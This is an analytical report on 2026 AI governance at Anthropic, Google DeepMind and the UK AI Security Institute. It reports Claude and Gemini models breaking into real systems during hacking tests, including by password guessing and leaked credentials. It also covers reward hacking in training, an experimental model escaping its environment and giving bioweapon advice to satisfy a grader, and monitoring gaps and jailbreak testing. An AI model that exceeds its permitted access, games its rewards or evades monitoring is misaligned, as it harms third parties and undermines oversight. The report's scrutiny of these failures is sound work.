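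Employees have more information and more at stake. Under version 3.0, they could read the unredacted Risk Reports. They can report breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns, a practice that embarrassed OpenAI in 2024. But version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, guarantees only that at least 200 employees can read the complete reports. Others get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic's stated reasons, secrecy and its rapid growth, are reasonable, but fewer people can now check whether the public version is fair.

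Staff can only report a breach if the rule is definite. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research twice between February and July 2026, and its threshold for new biological weapons once. The February wording of the biological threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The later wording covers models that can replace scarce world-class specialists, but the weapons need only be as destructive as COVID-19. The capability requirement therefore became harder to meet and the damage requirement easier. Such changes may well improve the definition, but an employee who thinks a model has crossed a threshold may find that the threshold has changed.

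The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to provide a more independent check. Anthropic set it up with five trustees who have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and who have no financial stake in the company. Their main power is to elect some of the directors through a special class of shares, with the number rising over time to a majority of the board. That majority could replace the chief executive. However, a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

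The trustees have less power over the policy itself. The board must consult them before changing it but doesn't need their consent, and didn't need it for the February rewrite. Version 3.0 gave them one real veto. Both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. Since April 2026, the trustees can also demand an outside review of a report and approve the reviewers. These powers are useful because they cover the argument a company under commercial pressure would most like to make, but the trustees still depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when the company is making it.

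The law constrains Anthropic a little. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. This protects directors who choose caution but hardly compels them to do so. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and penalising them for not following it. Anthropic meets that duty through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53 also allows developers to amend their frameworks, so a regulator can penalise a developer for violating its framework but not for weakening it.

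Together, these restraints make it hard for Anthropic to break its policy secretly but leave it fairly easy to relax the policy openly. This is better than a promise nobody can check, but it is a much weaker commitment than many readers thought the 2023 wording made.

### What went wrong in the 2026 tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside organisation's test environment had been left open to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions in a test where it was deliberately given internet access. In all these tests the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, so that testers could measure what they could do.

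Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. Testers had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and the models may have explained away evidence of the real internet, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. The models were also willing to do harm to solve a narrow task. The test's design made matters worse, because the instructions wrongly stated there was no internet access and one fictional target shared its name with a real website.

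Anthropic had relied mostly on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually had software review only a sample of the records afterwards. According to a letter to the company published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking through its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The letter argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and Anthropic's description of its monitoring gives little reason to disagree.

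The company then stopped several kinds of work:

- It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and resumed them after setting new conditions for its partners.
- It briefly paused its own hacking tests while it installed a filter that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.
- It paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some stayed closed until staff could review them by hand.

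Nolan (2026) noted that this made Anthropic the second leading lab, after OpenAI, to reveal such a pause. The policy did not require the pause, but since April the company had stated explicitly that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy did not cover. The pause shows that a company can stop without a binding promise, but Anthropic alone decided how long to stop and when it had done enough.

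Some of the new conditions are simple. Before each test, partners must check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, since a model facing an impossible task tends to look for a workaround. They must also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no internet access.

### Warnings from the training process

Anthropic suspects that the deeper cause was training. If a practice task in reinforcement learning is badly designed, a model may earn its reward by cheating. In February 2026 staff noticed such cheating in an early version of Mythos and discarded three days of training. By spring the company was producing practice tasks faster than its reviewers could vet them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own private reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because such training may teach models to hide what they are thinking.

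In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system to prevent faults in them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults and put them back only after repair. It later found that human reviewers in the rebuilt system had dismissed some of the automatic warnings as false alarms, which left bad tasks in use. This may have been an example of normalisation of deviance.

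To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 practice tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the view that cheating in training can lead to wider misconduct. It does not show how far such cheating explains the real incidents, and Anthropic does not claim that it was the only cause.

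In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. This is a sensible way for an organisation to retain what it learned from an accident, though the test will catch a repeat of this fault more reliably than a new one.

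### Moving 150 engineers

The reform that took the most resources began before Anthropic knew about any of these incidents. In early April, the company made the security of its own systems a company-wide priority, ahead of other work and sometimes research. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

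The salaries were probably a much smaller cost than the features that customers did not get, which are harder to price. If all 150 stayed for three months and each cost the company $500,000 a year, the bill would be about $19 million. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the company takes in $19 million in about two and a half hours.

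The transfer is still strong evidence of priorities, because product managers lost people and time that they wanted. Anthropic acted on a forecast, whereas OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers after a public scandal. Anthropic's exit conditions were also a better design than a sprint with a fixed end date, because a team could not stop until it had met them.

But the company chose to protect the files that contain its models, customers' data and its own computing clusters, because a theft of any of these would damage it directly. Tests run by outside partners got much less attention, although a failure there would hurt people outside the company. The first unauthorised intrusion took place in the same month that the security drive began. Anthropic itself wrote that this work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

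### Embedded evaluators, a resignation and the share sale

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators to work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, although it had rewritten its safety policy because of the limits of acting alone. The two positions are consistent because hosting evaluators burdens a company far less than pausing does.

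Anthropic had already said in August that it planned to have METR review the summer's incidents independently, but a review of past events is narrower than the pledge. The external review in Anthropic's written policy is also narrower. Reviewers receive a nearly complete Risk Report, can ask follow-up questions and may publish criticism, but they work from what Anthropic has written, whereas evaluators inside the company could compare the report with what staff are doing. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect two months before the pledge, so unless a later version includes it, the pledge depends on Amodei's word. OpenAI's version of the scheme shows that such a promise can become much narrower once a company writes the detailed terms.

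A few days before the essay appeared, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, and so gave up money. That makes it more likely that he believes his warning, but not that the warning is right. He was warning about AI in general, so his statement is not evidence that Anthropic had broken its policy.

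The company's public position was close to his. In its August post, Anthropic had called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of the industry "as soon as possible", and said that some of its leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for this. Amodei's essay took the same position. The disagreement is over what to do until such coordination exists. Anthropic thinks it can do more good by staying at the frontier and arguing for restraint, while an employee who expects catastrophe may not want to help build the next model until others agree.

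Financial pressure makes the company's choice easier to defend but also harder to trust. Quartz pointed out that Amodei had called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap" in a January 2026 essay. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent from an annual rate of $65 billion, each week's delay would cost $125 million. Every executive could see that loss, but not the harm that the delay prevented.

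Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public would add to the commercial pressure on the company, since new investors will expect growth and employees with shares will watch the price. It could also make the company's promises more enforceable, because investors can sue over misleading statements. That would give lawyers good reason to prefer "we would strongly consider pausing" to "we commit to pause". Anthropic had already softened its wording in this way before selling any shares to the public.

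## Google DeepMind: merging two research organisations

Researchers at Google DeepMind have had to adapt to a merger. In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind, a London laboratory that had long kept some distance from its owner, with Google Brain, a research team inside the company. Google has since moved more and more product work into the new unit. Google DeepMind faces no share sale of its own, because it belongs to Alphabet, the listed company that also owns Google.

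### DeepMind and Brain before 2023

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $500 million or $600 million, depending on the account. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that let it operate as a separate entity, according to 1843 magazine's *DeepMind and Google* (2019). Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* places DeepMind among Alphabet's "other bets", the ventures outside Google's main business. Google Brain worked much closer to products. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff in *Google DeepMind*, their merger announcement, that Google had used AI since 2016 to improve Search, YouTube, Gmail and its phone cameras.

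Both labs published a great deal. Brain researchers helped write the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly all its rivals. DeepMind released AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. More than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used it, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Publishing gave scientists standing among their peers and did Google little harm at the time.

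DeepMind's managers wanted more independence than the sale had given them. They proposed several options to Alphabet, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Instead, an ethics board of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Even a spin-out might not have made the lab very independent, since it would still have needed somebody to pay for its computing power, which OpenAI's Superalignment team later lacked.

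### Why Google merged them

Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared that ChatGPT would take users away from its search engine. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain as an attempt to avoid falling behind. Hassabis told staff that they needed to work faster, collaborate better and make decisions more simply, and that the merger would combine their talent with Google's computing power (Google DeepMind, 2023).

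Merging two labs lets a company put more computing power into a single model. If a company gives each lab 10,000 chips and each trains its own large model, neither can match a rival that trains one model on 20,000 chips. A merged lab can use all 20,000 chips for one model without the company buying more, and one team can prepare the data and code that two teams used to prepare separately. However, the company loses its second attempt, which might have succeeded where the first failed.

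Hassabis became chief executive of the merged unit. Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai rather than Hassabis, according to the announcement, *Google DeepMind*. SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023) reported that the rest of the leadership came from both groups and that a new scientific board would oversee the research.

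### Product work enters the lab

By April 2024 Google had combined its machine-learning infrastructure and developer teams, partly to allocate computing power better. That month it announced a further consolidation of teams in *Building for our AI future*. The teams responsible for the Gemini app, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, and for Google's tools for outside developers also moved into Google DeepMind. By August 2026 the app had more than 950 million monthly users. A lab that runs an app of that size gets complaints about it every day but hears few about stalled research.

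Google DeepMind's scientific projects lost staff. In July 2026, the Financial Times found that most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers had moved to other work within a year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

On 5 August Hassabis gave up running the lab to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis listed Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities as Gemini models, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. Dean left to start a company with another senior Google engineer.

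*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Google denied this and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. That may be so, but the lab no longer has its own chief executive. If Google's product plans conflict with a long research project, the person who must defend the project to Pichai is now also responsible for the app.

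### What the merger achieved

Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, prompting Sam Altman to declare his own "code red" at OpenAI. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer (*The infinity machine*, 2026), gives the merger much of the credit. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), he described how Hassabis brought in "strike teams", a method from video-game development. Researchers who might have pursued their own ideas instead worked on shared code towards a defined result, and Gemini overtook OpenAI's models on benchmarks within two and a half years.

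Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby is therefore a good source on what Hassabis was trying to do, but Hassabis is not a neutral judge of whether it worked.

The lead did not last. Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in July. By August, its strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on an independent index, the index's co-founder told Nolan. United Daily News reported in October that Google had since shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first.

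The merged unit therefore gained the lead and lost it again with much the same structure. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the front without a merger, and Google would have had its chips, data and money anyway. The merger probably helped by concentrating computing power and ending duplicate work, since those gains follow from its design, but it is harder to credit the merger with the quality of any particular model.

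The merger may also have made one mistake more damaging. An engineer told Nolan that in 2025 Google had concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and had neglected coding, where its rivals were pulling ahead. When one lab sets everyone's priorities, nobody else is working on what it overlooks. Two labs might have covered both chat and coding, though they might equally have both concentrated on competing with ChatGPT.

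The effort to catch up also exhausted people. The same engineer reported working 60-hour weeks for a long time. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Employees attributed the departures to frustration at being behind, aggressive recruiting, and the hope of getting rich when rivals sold shares. Google paid some staff large bonuses to stay. The merger is not solely to blame, because the race would have been tiring however Google organised its research.

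### Restrictions on publishing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former researchers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Generative AI papers that the lab considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and scientists often had to persuade several colleagues that their work was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said they could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer paper now. According to Sherwood News, researchers also said the lab had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

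According to the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, the lab replied that under the rules researchers learned early on what they could publish, which saved them wasted effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Google also has a commercial reason for secrecy, since OpenAI built ChatGPT on an idea that Google had published. And when a lab turns down a weak paper, the scientists who wrote it may blame the policy.

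Even so, the rules change which projects are worth a researcher's time. Suppose a paper needs the consent of three colleagues. If each independently agrees to an ordinary paper 80 per cent of the time, it has a 51 per cent chance of approval (0.8³). If each agrees only half the time to a paper that makes Gemini look bad, its chance falls to 12.5 per cent. Researchers who want a job elsewhere need papers to show what they can do, and the six-month wait gives rivals time to publish the same idea first. Work that improves Gemini earns researchers credit inside the company whether or not it is published, so they have good reason to avoid studying Gemini's faults even if no manager tells them to.

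This matters for safety because outsiders learn about a model's weaknesses partly from its maker's research. If flattering results are easier to publish than unflattering ones, the published record will make the models look better than the lab knows them to be. Counting papers would not reveal the problem, because Google DeepMind could publish hundreds a year and still hold back the most important ones.

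### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was already late with one safety document when the publishing rules became known. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to say whether outsiders such as AI safety institutes had helped test them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025). In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust.

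Google released the model as a "preview", which may explain why the model card was late. But the public could already use the model, and a harmful answer does the same damage whatever the company calls it. Google had benchmark results ready, since it claimed at launch to beat competitors by "meaningful margins". The late card suggests that a missing safety document could not hold up a launch. It does not prove that the tests were late, because staff may have finished testing and not yet written up the results.

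### Military contracts and the union

After staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over how the Pentagon uses Google's models, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. About 600 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

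Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at the lab for more than two years, resigned in June. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, he wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal. Research scientist Andreas Kirsch and engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October.

The merger made it harder for DeepMind's staff to avoid contributing to the Pentagon contract. A London scientist who did not want to do military work could once have chosen research far from any product, but now anyone who improves Gemini also improves what the Pentagon receives. The merger did not cause the contract, since OpenAI and xAI signed similar ones and the protests over Maven came five years before the merger.

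In May 2026 London staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that their demands included an end to military use of Google's AI by the United States and Israel, the return of the 2018 promise, a right to refuse work on moral grounds and an independent ethics body. Employees were seeking independent oversight through unions five years after DeepMind's managers had sought independence and got an ethics board dominated by Google executives.

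The CWU announced that 98 per cent had voted in favour, but only its own members at DeepMind had voted (Fortune, 2026), so the result is weak evidence of what other staff wanted. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot covering about 1,000 staff. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a CWU officer who said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith from the outset. Earlier that month, after a change in the law, it had agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit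 in its British offices, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

Winning a union ballot might not give staff a say over work for the Pentagon. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), published by a labour public-relations agency, reports Google's argument that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday. If Google is right, the employees' power over military work will come mainly from how hard they are to replace. Some have considered "research strikes", in which they would refuse work likely to improve Gemini significantly.

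Steinhorn also reports that researchers' contracts forbid them to criticise DeepMind for the rest of their lives, and that the company is looking to change this after Liguori made the clause public. OpenAI had to release most of its former employees from a similar clause in 2024. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of retaliation, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google answered that staff have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation. Such channels work better for reporting a broken rule than for objecting to a contract that the company's leaders have signed and publicly defended.

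### Three break-ins and seven weeks of silence

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test run by Irregular, an outside security firm. As in Anthropic's incidents, the test accidentally gave the model internet access, and its fictional target had the name of a real company. The model guessed passwords until it got into one system, and entered the other two with login details it found in public repositories.

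Irregular told the labs concerned in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, but Google disclosed nothing until The Wall Street Journal asked about the break-ins in September. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google then confirmed them on 18 September. Heather Adkins, a vice-president of security engineering at Google, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests.

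Google argued that the public did not need to know because the model had done no harm. It compared the episode to a "bug bounty", according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). The comparison is poor because companies that offer bug bounties invite people to look for flaws in their systems, and these three companies had not. Adkins also said that the model had "acted appropriately". By Google's account, it stopped each time it identified a system as real, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 continued after identifying one as possibly real. Stopping was better, but Gemini had already broken in by then.

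Google's silence probably did little damage to security, since Irregular had already warned the other labs and said it had fixed the faults. But it kept the incidents from legislators and the public while they were debating similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Harm is also a bad test for deciding which intrusions to disclose, because whether an intrusion causes harm depends partly on luck. If Google reports only the harmful ones, outsiders cannot tell how often its models come close to causing harm.

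## The British AI Security Institute: building a technical body inside the civil service

Google said nothing for seven weeks about its model's break-ins, which left legislators relying on companies to report their own failures. Britain has tried to reduce that reliance by employing its own staff to test models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 of the most advanced models in its first two and a half years, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026*.

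Wilson's constraints on public managers should make a technical body inside the civil service hard to staff, because the specialists who understand frontier models are among the most sought-after employees in the world. AISI has worked around several of these constraints, but it still has no legal right to access any model.

### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street. He recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report. That year his government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* argued that the taskforce should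 report directly to the prime minister, because gradual reform would be too slow for a technology this important. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, Sunak announced the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute. A Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The institute's leaders have had unusually direct access to ministers. In August 2025 Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) says she would split her time between the two jobs and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In most departments, a researcher's finding reaches a minister through several ranks of officials, any of whom may soften it or leave it out, but Leung could bypass them. However, part of her time now went to a broader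 agenda, which included promoting the benefits of AI as well as preparing for its effects.

Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would remain vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The institute had also changed directors. In May its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly a top AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. By September Henry de Zoete was director, and by late November he and Nate Burnikell both held that title.

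By Schein's reasoning, so much leadership turnover is likely to leave a three-year-old organisation with a weak culture. Making Leung vice-chair is an easy way to keep her knowledge available, provided her successors ask for it. Hogarth, who is still chair, also remembers why the institute made its early choices.

### Getting round the recruitment rules

By law, the British civil service must appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, and an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, checks that it does. AISI asked the Commission for help in 2024. In *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that the people AISI wanted were some of the most heavily recruited in their fields and had firm expectations about how employers would treat them.

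One result was a trial of "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire faster while keeping interviews and oversight. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, described them in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Hiring speed can matter as much as salary. If good candidates each have a one in four chance each month of accepting another job, an employer that takes one month to hire keeps 75 per cent of them, while one that takes five months keeps 24 per cent.

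AISI also pays more than a government office normally could. Its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and senior leaders may earn more. It advertised one research job outside the government's standard pay framework for technology staff because the work required deep expertise in frontier AI. AISI says on its careers page that it can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, and that interviewees need not use the rigid answer formats common in the civil service. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, is a 25-year-old American. The Government Digital Service had earlier brought outside technologists into Whitehall in a similar way.

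Even £145,000 is far below what the labs offer, and many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions. They are attracted mostly by the cause, which Wilson and Clark would call a purposive incentive. Some describe the job as a government "tour of duty". That phrase also suggests a weakness, because people on a tour of duty expect to leave and will take with them what they know about which tests gave misleading results.

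Outsiders bring conflicts of interest as well as skill. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid suspicion. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and possibly at $900 billion by the time of the New York Times report. Over that period, a $10,000 holding could have grown to as much as $2.25 million, before dilution from later share issues.

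Conflicts of interest that arise when people leave are harder to deal with. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, a Commons committee told the AI minister that it was concerned about a new global lobbying role for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford's case does not show any fault at AISI. But if AISI staff expect to return to industry after a few years, some will be testing a future employer's products.

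### The rules that remain

Wallich says that rigid promotion structures still frustrate the institute's staff. In much of the civil service, a large pay rise requires promotion to a higher grade, which usually means managing more people. A researcher who has become twice as good at breaking safeguards may not want to manage anyone, and a lab can pay her more without making her a manager.

According to Wallich, the security clearance process is long and can prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for many years from sharing what they know in classified settings. AISI gained the freedom to recruit abroad, but the vetting rules may keep its foreign recruits out of meetings where their findings matter. A colleague with clearance can present the work but may be unable to answer technical questions about it.

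He also criticises name-blind recruitment, which hides applicants' identities from assessors, and standardised panels, which judge every applicant the same way. Both are meant to make recruitment fair. In a field of a few hundred specialists, the best evidence about someone is often a paper or program with their name on it, which assessors in a blind process have to ignore. His complaint is reasonable, but the small field also makes favouritism more likely, since recruiters and candidates often know one another. Assessors could read a candidate's code without knowing who wrote it, which would keep most of the evidence and some of the protection against favouritism.

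### What the institute costs

Press reports give several figures for AISI's budget. Mint's column *AI oversight* says the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The New York Times report says the government has backed it with £360 million. In October 2026 ministers announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives a still larger sum.

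| Figure | Source | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million | Mint | One year's budget |
| £240 million | Mint | A settlement for several years, made in 2025 |
| £360 million | The Star | All funding since 2023, as it stood in mid-2026 |
| £120 million | The Straits Times | Additional money announced on 24 October 2026 |
| £500 million | 10 Downing Street | Frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils |

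The first three figures are compatible. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years, about the length of a government spending plan. The other £120 million of the £360 million would then date from before 2025, and most of it would be the taskforce's initial £100 million. The October announcement was also for £120 million, but it came months after the New York Times report, so it would be additional money. If this reading is right, the government has now committed about £480 million to the institute. This is a reconstruction, because none of the sources breaks its figure down.

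Ministers did not say how many years the new £120 million would cover. If it covers three, it will add £40 million a year and raise the annual budget by about 60 per cent. The institute already has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year.

Salaries probably take less than half of the institute's £66 million. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees, and Mint more than 100 technical staff. Even 200 people at £150,000 each would cost only £30 million. Much of the rest presumably goes to computing power and outside research. The institute could therefore afford to pay its best researchers more, but the government's view of what a public servant should earn prevents it.

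### What the new name changed

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". The reform was in name only, and it was unusual for a minister to say so publicly.

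The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on crimes such as making child sexual abuse images. It also gained a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The government said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) claimed that the new name reflected what the team had always done, and that other parts of the department dealt with bias.

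The institute's website had previously suggested a broader purpose. Politico noticed that the site had dropped references to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and harming individual welfare. It had also replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for testing models, and no longer gave public accountability as a reason. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, which quotes these findings, described the new name as mainly an attempt to please Donald Trump. It still welcomed the change, arguing that combining work on bias with work on catastrophe had made it harder to agree on either.

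The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the defence partnership on the grounds that frontier models in military use carry security risks of their own. Other critics feared that "security" would mean focusing on criminals and hostile states and neglecting the possibility of AI systems escaping control. Hogarth said at the time that the institute still took loss of control seriously.

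Its later research supports him. In 2026 AISI was studying whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. In 2025 it published a study of how chatbots can change people's political opinions, so it was still studying social effects too. The main loss was probably research on unfair treatment, though AISI may have done little of it before. Other officials could take on that research, but they do not have AISI's early access to models.

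### Who uses the findings

AISI serves several groups that want different things. Labs want to learn about faults privately so they can fix them. Security agencies want to know what an enemy could do with a model, and ministers want advice they can act on. The public mostly sees published reports, because the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

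Davies's team helps labs most directly. In 2026 it spent about six hours getting round the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot until the model gave hacking tips, then passed the method to OpenAI. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies told the New York Times. *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, CIR Magazine's summary of AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, reports that testers had once needed only minutes to find a general way past a model's safety rules and later needed longer, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

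One would expect longer times if the labs were repairing the faults AISI found. But the labs also employ their own testers and hear from other outsiders, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the institute. AISI could make its contribution clearer, without naming anyone, by publishing for each serious fault when it told the developer, when the developer claimed to have fixed it, and whether the same attack worked on the next model.

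One finding, about Anthropic's Mythos model, is easier for outsiders to trace. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it publicly, fearing it could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its results six days after the announcement. It found Mythos substantially more capable of cyber attack than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). On 15 April two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, wrote to British business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026), warning that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses that only rare experts could find before.

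The ministers might have written the letter anyway, since Anthropic had already called its model dangerous and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre was issuing his own warning. AISI gave them confirmation from people with no product to sell. Sending a letter was also an easy decision, and it did not oblige any company to repair its systems.

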